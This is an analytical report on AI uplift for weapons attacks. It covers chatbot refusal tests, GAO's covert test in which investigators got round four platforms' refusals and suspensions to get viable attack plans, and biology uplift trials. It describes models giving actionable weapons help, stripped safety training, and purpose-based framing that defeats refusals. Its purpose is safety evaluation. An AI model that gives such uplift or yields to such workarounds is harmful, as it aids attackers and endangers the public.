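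To judge how useful the answers were, the testers used software to run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time. They then graded how far each model's answer went beyond the search results. On this measure, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that exceeded what was publicly available online. Nine gave technically accurate instructions that the testers thought someone could act on.

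Counting the models that slipped at least once overstates how often models slip. If each model had faced 30 questions on these weapons, a slip rate of less than 3% per answer would account for 15 of the 27 slipping at least once. But a single slip may be enough for an attacker who has time to keep asking.

A search baseline makes this a better test than a collection of alarming transcripts. But nobody watched people search, so the baseline could be too high for a novice or too low for someone who keeps looking for weeks. Hadley also doesn't report who graded the answers or how often two graders agreed.

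Hadley calls every figure a lower bound, since real users ask follow-up questions and try again after a refusal. That seems right for how much information users can get from the models. But the figures may not be a lower bound on how much that information helps them, because nobody in the study tried to use the advice.

### Open-weight and closed models

Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight. Two of these were copies from which outsiders had removed the safety training, and they helped with 89% and 100% of requests. Without these two, the overall share of useful answers would fall from a third to about 28%, assuming that every model faced the same number of requests and that all the help from the two copies counted as useful.

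Tech Against Terrorism found that, among models with their safeguards intact, being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and the Chinese company MiniMax came close behind. Apart from the two altered copies, two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest.

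These rankings are rough because the test included only four closed models, and each model's score, based on about 92 answers, has a margin of error of around ten percentage points. A model may also look safe partly because it knows little, which may be true of Falcon3, a family of small models. A clearer difference between open-weight and closed models is that a company can still repair a closed model after release if it fails a test like this one.

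How often the models helped depended heavily on the reason a user gave. When the testers changed only the stated purpose of requests, the share the models helped with rose from 17% to 42%. Safeguards that depend on the stated purpose mainly stop people who admit they want to do harm.

The models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but only about a third of those concerning edged weapons, getting hold of firearms, or improvised chemical weapons. The low refusal rate is more worrying for improvised chemical weapons, which take more skill, than for knives, where answers can do little to lower the skill floor.

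Hadley thinks people who make the usual objection, that the information was online anyway, focus too much on finding a single decisive instruction. A long exchange with an AI model might settle someone's doubts, correct a mistake and make the person feel that somebody takes the plan seriously. Some of that would increase the person's ability to act, but most of it would increase their willingness, as Islamic State's remote coaches often did.

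The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN found similar weaknesses in a test of ten popular chatbots. Their researchers posed as users who hinted at violent plans, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings. According to ASIS International's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek ended a conversation about choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Its safeguards clearly failed, but the reply is weak evidence of uplift because gun shops and hunting magazines also give advice on rifles.

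### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

Single questions can't show what a persistent user could get. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested this in spring 2026 by having investigators pose as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used AI platforms in the country. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced information for an attack in less than 12 hours. GAO released the report in November without revealing which platform had produced which plan.

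Every platform refused requests, removed material or suspended an account, but the investigators got past these obstacles each time with techniques that GAO calls common. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, says the investigators' prepared requests failed on all four platforms, so they had to adapt as they went. One company suspended the undercover account, but only after testing had ended. A suspension that late doesn't prevent planning, but it could still help stop an attack if the company also alerted the police, because an attacker with a finished plan needs time to gather materials.

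To check the plans, GAO investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electricity companies, found suggested materials on sale, and visited suggested locations. They built nothing and could not verify every step. GAO called a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out with the information provided, which is a lower standard than expecting the attack to succeed.

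ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the investigators tested each platform only once. Four successes in four tests are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40%. Even at 40%, the safeguards would offer little protection, because a user who fails can start again or switch to another chatbot. Three independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 78% of the time.

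The test is much weaker evidence about skill. GAO acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence*, a short public summary, that the information "wasn't new" but says the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The test had no comparison group working without AI, so the weeks or months are an estimate. The testers were also professional investigators, even if their invented users were not. They may have recognised a useful answer, or a gap in a plan, sooner than a novice would. GAO says the time needed could depend on the user's experience.

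The two scenarios also require different amounts of skill. Gunmen badly damaged a Californian substation in 2013, long before chatbots could have helped them, so a plan for shooting at one is weak evidence of whether AI lowers the skill floor. A large bombing takes more skill, but even with a viable plan, someone must still make the device. The Khayat brothers in Sydney gave up on making explosives even with a human coach.

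### What the companies replied

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they test their systems continually and rely on several layers of protection. All four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, ABC News reports. GAO tested the products before these changes, so its results can't show whether the changes worked.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy. About 99% of the responses were therefore acceptable individually by OpenAI's count, but together they gave investigators what GAO considered a viable plan. OpenAI's policy may be too loose for long conversations, or most of the plan may have consisted of ordinary facts that no company could sensibly withhold, such as when a public event takes place. In either case, a benchmark that grades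 single answers, as Tech Against Terrorism's does, would miss a plan that someone assembles from harmless-looking pieces.

Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the GAO study, plans hearings on AI risks in January. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) quotes her as saying, "The AI public safety threat is no longer theoretical." The study found that safeguards failed on four of the most used products in the world, which partly supports her, but it doesn't show that anyone can now carry out an attack they couldn't have carried out before.

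### From an available answer to an able attacker

Leading models now have the relevant knowledge and do not reliably withhold it from people who want to do harm, so knowledge and refusal tests cannot rule out serious uplift. If the models had lacked the knowledge or reliably withheld it, there would be little reason to run expensive trials with human participants. Even when an answer gets past the safeguards, it adds to someone's ability only if it is correct, new to that person and usable.

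Small error rates matter in long tasks. If a model is right 95% of the time and a plan depends on ten of its answers, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. An expert would catch more of the mistakes than a novice, so the same model can be more dependable for experts, who need it less. A user who reports a failure to the model may also get a correction, which tests of single answers can't detect.

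Whether a model's answer is new to a user depends on what that user already knows. An answer that improves on a web search may still be familiar to anyone with a chemistry degree, and a test that leaves out the user can't measure that difference.

Even help that experts rate highly may not materially improve people's performance, as with the chemical attack plans in the experiment by Amazon and Nemesys Insights.

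## Trials of AI help with written biology and planning tasks

In a written trial, some participants can use an AI model and the internet, others can use only the internet, and graders compare the two groups' work. Participants may write answers to laboratory questions, a protocol (step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure) or a plan for an imaginary attack. Two trials published in early 2024 found little or no benefit from AI, but most trials since 2025 have found large gains.

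### The trials of 2024

RAND tested two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, randomly assigned 12 three-person teams to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a chatbot. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone used to working with language models. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

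Four biologists scored the plans' biology and four security experts scored their operations, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's viability was the geometric mean of the two scores, which penalises a plan that is strong on one side and weak on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its viability was √(4.50 × 1.25) = 2.37, while an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

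Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. If the chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 64% of the time. With only 12 plans, however, the estimate is imprecise. The teams' individual scores imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible.

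Both chatbots had their safeguards on. One refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. One team using the second chatbot reported getting the information it needed, but its plan scored the lowest of the 12.

Mouton and colleagues also gave chatbots to three extra teams with different backgrounds. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. No similar team worked without a chatbot, so the chatbots may have helped them a little, but evidently not enough to replace a biologist. The third team specialised in getting round safeguards and scored highest, at 5.24. However, its plan did not go through the panel discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average, and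 judging from the chat logs, its success appears to have come mainly from careful reading of scientific papers.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 100 people working alone. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Everyone did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers on a ten-point scale. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 for the experts and 0.41 for the students.

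None of these gains was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI used a stricter threshold to account for its many comparisons. If a study makes 20 independent comparisons and there are no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the accuracy gain would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy.

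Only the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students used the ordinary version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. The trial therefore can't show how much of the experts' larger gain came from their expertise and how much from the lack of refusals.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organisations may have overstated their conclusions. RAND had tested whether chatbots improved a plan, which is a narrower question than whether they increase the risk of an attack. The objection applies equally to later trials with more alarming results.

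### Novices with AI against experts without it

By mid-2025 the models were much stronger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices access to several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, partway through, Claude Opus 4. Ten participants, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer computer-based tasks, typically one each, either with AI or without. The study used eight sets of tasks, with time limits from an hour and a half to 13 hours.

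With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a risk ratio of about 3.5. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), overstates this change because it is an odds ratio. The average score rose from 5% to 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10% to 41% on a similar test about human pathogens.

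Zhang and colleagues also compared novices with AI to experts without it, which is the comparison needed to estimate a fall in the skill floor. The novices did better on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They scored 28% to the experts' 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 41% to 31% on the pathogen test, but did worse on a test of general molecular biology, scoring 25% to the experts' 33%.

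This comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half on these tests. The extra time could explain some of the novices' lead over the experts, but it can't explain the gain from AI, since novices without AI had just as long and still did badly.

AI did not help with the longest task, a virology design problem in several stages. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the task required interpreting information rather than finding it. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other tests may have come from finding the right information. The evidence is thin because only about 15 people did the task and the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions, but the task was closer to a whole project than exam questions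 are.

Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 61% and 42%. Many novices would have scored higher by copying a good model's answer. Novices could therefore improve their results with the same models if they learned when to trust them. But when copying is the best strategy, a high score is poor evidence that the person understood the material.

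The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of difficult academic questions, on which assisted novices scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. However, some participants had found questions from this test online, so the novices' lead may not have come from combining human and machine judgement.

Novices also had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time, and those without it about 35%. In a real project, such misplaced certainty could lead them to work for weeks on a procedure that would never succeed.

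The models kept their public safeguards, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that these hardly hindered anyone, because 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. Some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it. Many of the questions also resembled ordinary laboratory problems, which a model has less reason to refuse than a request for a weapon.

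### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic reports its trials in the system cards it publishes when it releases a model. The *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers trials of whether the model helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a full acquisition plan. Some groups had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude. Anthropic removed the model's safeguards for the trial, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift from Claude as notable, and it contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards.

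Later trials used biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons or biodefence. These trials can measure whether AI helps a trained scientist do a specialist's work, but not its effect on novices. Participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult-to-make virus. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, participants with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet.

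In April 2026, Anthropic published results on the same kind of task for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, again without safeguards. The 12 biologists who used it earned about 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for six biologists who had only the internet, a ratio of 1.7. Graders also counted critical failures, which are mistakes that would each ruin the whole procedure. These could occur at 18 places in the protocol.

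| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

People using the newer Opus model did worse than those using the older one, but the older model's users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The difference could also be chance, since each group had ten people. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist, so the biologists seem to have added little.

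No participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 critical failures as a notable result.

In a separate trial, ten biologists tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack with help from Mythos Preview. Graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The trial had no control group working without AI, so the graders had to judge how much the model contributed.

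In June 2026, Anthropic reported a chemical trial of its next model, Claude Mythos 5, in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. The trial found significant uplift, but one unusually weak or strong chemist can greatly shift the average of a comparison group of three. In the biological trial, five three-person teams used the model, and no team worked without it. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

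### Who still runs them

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute reviewed seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial the year before, so the list evidently left out older models. Amazon has since run its experiment on attack plans with Nemesys Insights, and researchers at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio led the trial of novices.

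Anthropic's comparison groups shrank during 2026, from six people in April to three in June. Its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests by experts and non-experts, but no comparison group limited to using the internet. Anthropic says in the card that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. That is reasonable for a model only modestly better than the last one, but several such improvements could add up to a large one that no trial has measured.

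Human trials are also expensive, and each one teaches more people about biological threats, which was one reason OpenAI limited the size of its own. Automated tests avoid both problems, but they have to be updated as models improve. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for developing no new automated tests of help with novel weapons since at least late May.

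### Whether AI helps novices or experts more

AI lowers the skill floor most if it helps people who know little. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview told Anthropic that it was most useful where the user knew least. One cautioned that this impression might arise partly because people don't recognise mistakes outside their own field. Anthropic's chemical tests of Mythos 5 suggested instead that users with more expertise got more out of the model.

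Anthropic has also compared general biologists with plant disease experts on a harmless task, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with a specialist in using AI models and had 16 hours with Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a plant disease expert. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the teams with plant disease experts scored slightly higher, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

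AI may have closed the gap between generalists and specialists, but the generalists already had doctorates in biology. The exercises also had no teams without AI, so the usual size of the gap on this task is unknown, and the figure of 72.5 days is the graders' guess. In the later exercise, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but this is also an opinion, since nobody tried the task without it.

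The results may conflict because the trials tested different kinds of work. Novices may gain more than experts on short questions, where they can copy a correct answer, but less on long plans, where the user has to catch the model's mistakes. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model more often caught its errors, which included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Other users carried the errors into their plans.

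### Why the results changed after 2024

The trials differ in so many ways that no single cause can explain the change.

| Trial | Models | Safeguards | Time per person | What graders scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | On | Up to 80 hours | Viability of an attack plan |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Off for experts, on for students | About 3 hours | Answers on five separate stages |
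| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 | On | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Mainly correct answers |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Off | 16 hours | Points and critical failures in a protocol |

Better models are probably the main reason. The chatbots in RAND's trial gave teams little they couldn't find on their own, but less than two years later o3 outscored most specialist virologists on practical questions. Anthropic's results also improved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with the same task, time limit and kind of participant.

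Removing safeguards must have helped in some trials, since refusals had slowed RAND's teams and OpenAI's students. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found a large gain with the safeguards on.

Longer sessions may explain why later trials found more uplift than OpenAI did. OpenAI's participants spent about 20 to 30 minutes on each task, which left little time to follow up on an answer. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI kept improving on most tests as they worked, while those without AI mostly stayed at the same level. But RAND's teams had more time than anyone in the later trials and still showed no gain, so more time helps only when the model can add something useful.

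Results also depend on how a trial is scored. A test of separate questions gives credit for each correct answer, even if the person could never combine them into a working project. RAND's experts judged whole plans, in which one bad mistake could cancel out a lot of good work. Anthropic counted both points and critical failures, which revealed a difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If it had counted only protocols without a critical failure, the score would have been zero with both models.

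Giving RAND's scenarios to new teams, with a current model and the same scoring, would better test how much the models themselves have changed.

### What a failing plan means

On RAND's scale, a plan needed at least 7 points to count as satisfactory. The best of the 12 main plans scored 5.11, which meant it had several modest flaws. The team that wrote it had a chatbot, but the plan scored well partly because it left some of the hardest biology to an outside supplier. An average plan scored between 3 and 4 and would have needed substantial revision to be usable.

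Anthropic's critical failures set a stricter standard, since a protocol with even one would fail if someone followed it exactly. A protocol with four is no better than one with seven by that standard, but it is better for a user who can find and correct mistakes. If a user had an even chance of fixing each failure, independently of the others, they would fix all seven 0.8% of the time (0.5⁷) and all four 6.3% of the time (0.5⁴). The user would be eight times as likely to fix all the critical failures in the protocol with four, even though graders had correctly marked both protocols as failures.

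Someone planning a real attack could also keep revising after the 16 hours and tell the model what had gone wrong, though how much that would help is uncertain. Testers of Mythos 5 found that it recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors, and a novice might not notice them.

Graders can only predict whether a plan would succeed or fail, because nobody carries it out. They can miss a fatal mistake or reject an unfamiliar method that would have worked. Using several graders reduces these errors but doesn't remove them, because experts in the same field may share assumptions.

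People can score higher on written tasks by writing more. OpenAI suspected that this explained some of the gain in completeness, because models produce long, detailed answers, while people who search the internet don't always write down everything they find. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear.

Each of the five tasks in OpenAI's trial involved a different biological agent, so that no participant could combine the answers into a weapon. This precaution was sensible, but it meant the trial couldn't test whether GPT-4 helped anyone fit the parts of a project together and keep the whole consistent. Testers later found weaknesses in this area in much stronger models. Over long sessions, Mythos 5 tended to lose track of constraints that users had set earlier.

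The written trials also don't test whether people can buy materials without attracting attention, work in secret or carry on after a failure. Someone whose protocol earned a perfect score would still face most of the practical difficulty, since Anthropic notes that the procedure in its virus trial is hard for experts to carry out.

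## Trials of AI help in a real laboratory

In a laboratory trial, people do the work themselves and scientists test what they made, so nobody has to predict whether it would work, as graders of a written plan must. Such trials are rare because they take a long time to organise. The two most detailed compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, and both used harmless materials.

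### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology attempted a common three-day procedure that makes bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five, chosen at random, could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

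On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur about 26% of the time. People who failed could try again, and the paper reports that four people with AI and three without it had succeeded after two attempts. The figure of three may be a mistake, because the paper describes only one extra success in the group without AI, which would make two.

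Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so some participants may have succeeded only because of that help. The researchers concluded that the procedure was too easy to be a good test, because AI can add little when most people succeed without it.

The pilot was more useful for showing how AI advice goes wrong at the bench. While designing it, the researchers had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that confident mistakes like this can waste hours and make unsafe improvisation more likely. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, but participants then complained that its long, detailed answers slowed them down.

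### How the Active Site trial worked

A much larger trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work for Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. Righetti, who made the estimates for a lone attacker with an AI laboratory coach, was one of the two senior authors.

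The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many of them knew more biology than the average person. The trial offered them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in the laboratory.

The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production, which together represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring genetic material. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself.

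Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Staff taught them safety but not technique. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues' novices had much the same models in their written trial, but in the laboratory trial the models ran without the companies' safety filters. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before learning which group they were in.

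The internet-only group could use search engines, scientific papers and YouTube. Software blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. Participants could read discussion forums but could not post on them or message anyone for advice. The baseline was therefore what a novice can achieve without a human coach, which some attackers have had.

Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before testing, so the scientists who tested them did not know who had used AI. Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome in advance, which was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. After the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original one, but they did this before they knew which group had done better. These precautions matter because one funder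 was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies with an interest in reassuring results.

The organisers made the trial easier than a real project by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying the DNA assembly, and never asking anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. But participants could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, which made it harder. Their success rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often a real attempt would succeed.

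### What the two groups achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
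| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The evidence that AI helps is strongest for cell culture. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur 5.9% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a gap that meets the threshold. Leaving out people who stopped attending can distort a comparison, but the two groups lost similar numbers, 13 and 12. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically after three attempts instead of four. However, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks.

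More than half of the novices in the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, learning without a teacher to keep human cells alive and growing over several generations. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard, because people usually learn from a mentor how to avoid contamination and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. In the debate over tacit knowledge, this result supports the view that beginners can pick up basic laboratory skills fairly quickly, at least in a well-equipped laboratory where they have nothing to hide.

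Most people in both groups did not complete the other two core tasks, virus production and DNA assembly. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who managed both virus production and DNA assembly had completed all three core tasks. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about 2% of the internet-only group and 3% of the AI group would have managed both. The actual share was roughly three times as high in the internet-only group and twice as high in the AI group. People who did well at one difficult task tended to do well at another, as Righetti's treatment of perseverance would predict.

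### How AI could have helped without a significant result

The result for all three core tasks depends on only nine people. If two more AI users had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's short summary of the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result.

"No significant difference" means that a gap like the one observed could easily arise by chance if AI had no effect, not that AI had no effect. With an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, AI could have reduced success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If AI really raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 9.3%, a risk ratio of about 1.4, the AI group would still have fewer successes than the internet-only group in about a fifth of trials this size.

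The absolute difference is more informative about large effects. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that AI would raise the rate by 21.6 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%. The results make an effect of that size very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks.

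To detect smaller effects, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in ability between participants. They assumed that the tasks are related, so results from one task help to estimate AI's effect on another. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

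This model puts the probability that AI helps with such a task at 85.5%, which leaves about a one in seven chance that it makes no difference or makes people do worse. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. Three other versions of the model gave broadly similar overall estimates.

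The figure of 1.42 applies to a single task. In the chain model, three independent steps with that gain would multiply the chance of success by 2.9. The trial doesn't support so large an effect, since the same statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for all three core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

Partial progress is further evidence that AI helped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group did better at 21 of them, all but the last step of DNA assembly. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. If each task were a single coin toss, the AI group would win all four by luck one time in 16.

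In a separate analysis of how far each person got, the estimated probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The AI group also did better on three of the four measures of partial success that the researchers had registered in advance. On the fourth, for virus production, ten people in each group succeeded.

AI therefore probably helped novices start and make more progress, but the trial was too small to show whether it helped them finish. Partial progress does not give an attacker a weapon, but someone with more than eight weeks could build on it, so these gains may matter more outside the trial.

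AI had a much larger relative effect in the written trial by Zhang and colleagues, where it made novices about 3.5 times as accurate. The difference is partly due to the baselines, which were 5% in that trial and 55% for cell culture. But the intervals rule out a 3.5-fold gain on DNA assembly and virus production, where baselines were also low.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises partly because experts have already chosen the details in benchmark questions, while a novice in the laboratory has to decide what to ask.

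### How participants used AI

People in the AI group sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The ranking may slightly understate how helpful AI was, because participants rated each model separately and may have split their votes. Hong and colleagues think demonstrations may teach some things better than text, such as how to avoid contamination or what healthy cells look like. If so, part of what novices need was freely available before chatbots existed.

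Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, AI users became less confident that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users' loss of confidence was probably not just a reaction to how hard the work was.

Some participants may not have used the models well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could examine images. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that took part in the trial, notes that many people may be slow to learn to use AI well, so the trial may underestimate how much the models could help a more practised user. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not reliably more successful at cell culture. That comparison is hard to interpret because someone whose cells keep dying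 has more reason to ask for help.

Hong and colleagues also checked whether AI helped the least able people most. In cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to analyse, the benefit of AI did not differ reliably with people's experience of biology, experience of AI or score on a reasoning test. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had 1.95 times the odds of success without AI and 1.84 times the odds with it. AI therefore did not noticeably narrow the gap between stronger and weaker reasoners, although a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate narrowing.

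The trial also had no group of trained biologists working without AI, so it can't show how much of the novice-expert gap AI closes.

### Why people failed at DNA assembly

DNA assembly was the only task in which the AI group did worse than the internet-only group. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were not quicker to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials.

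Even so, the original analysis suggested that most AI users failed later, during the lab work. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people, or 21% of the 56, went on to complete the task. That pattern would fit the view that hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They went back to participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that many participants had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones.

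| AI users at each stage of DNA assembly | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | Not counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

The recount is based on each person's last attempt. Of the 29 people whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work was 41% instead of 21%. The group was small, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 26% to 59%. Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate "could be as high as" 41%, since nobody knows how the other 31 people would have done with a workable approach. Those who chose one may also have been more careful workers, in which case the rate for everyone would be lower.

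The recount changes which step looks like the barrier. About 48% of the 60 people who requested materials found a workable approach, and 41% of those then succeeded in the laboratory, so the two stages were about equally difficult. If all 60 had started with the right approach and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group that used only the internet.

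Choosing the materials and method involves no manual skill and could be done on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues had expected AI to be especially useful for it. The failures at this stage are therefore weak evidence about tacit knowledge and much stronger evidence about the quality of the advice.

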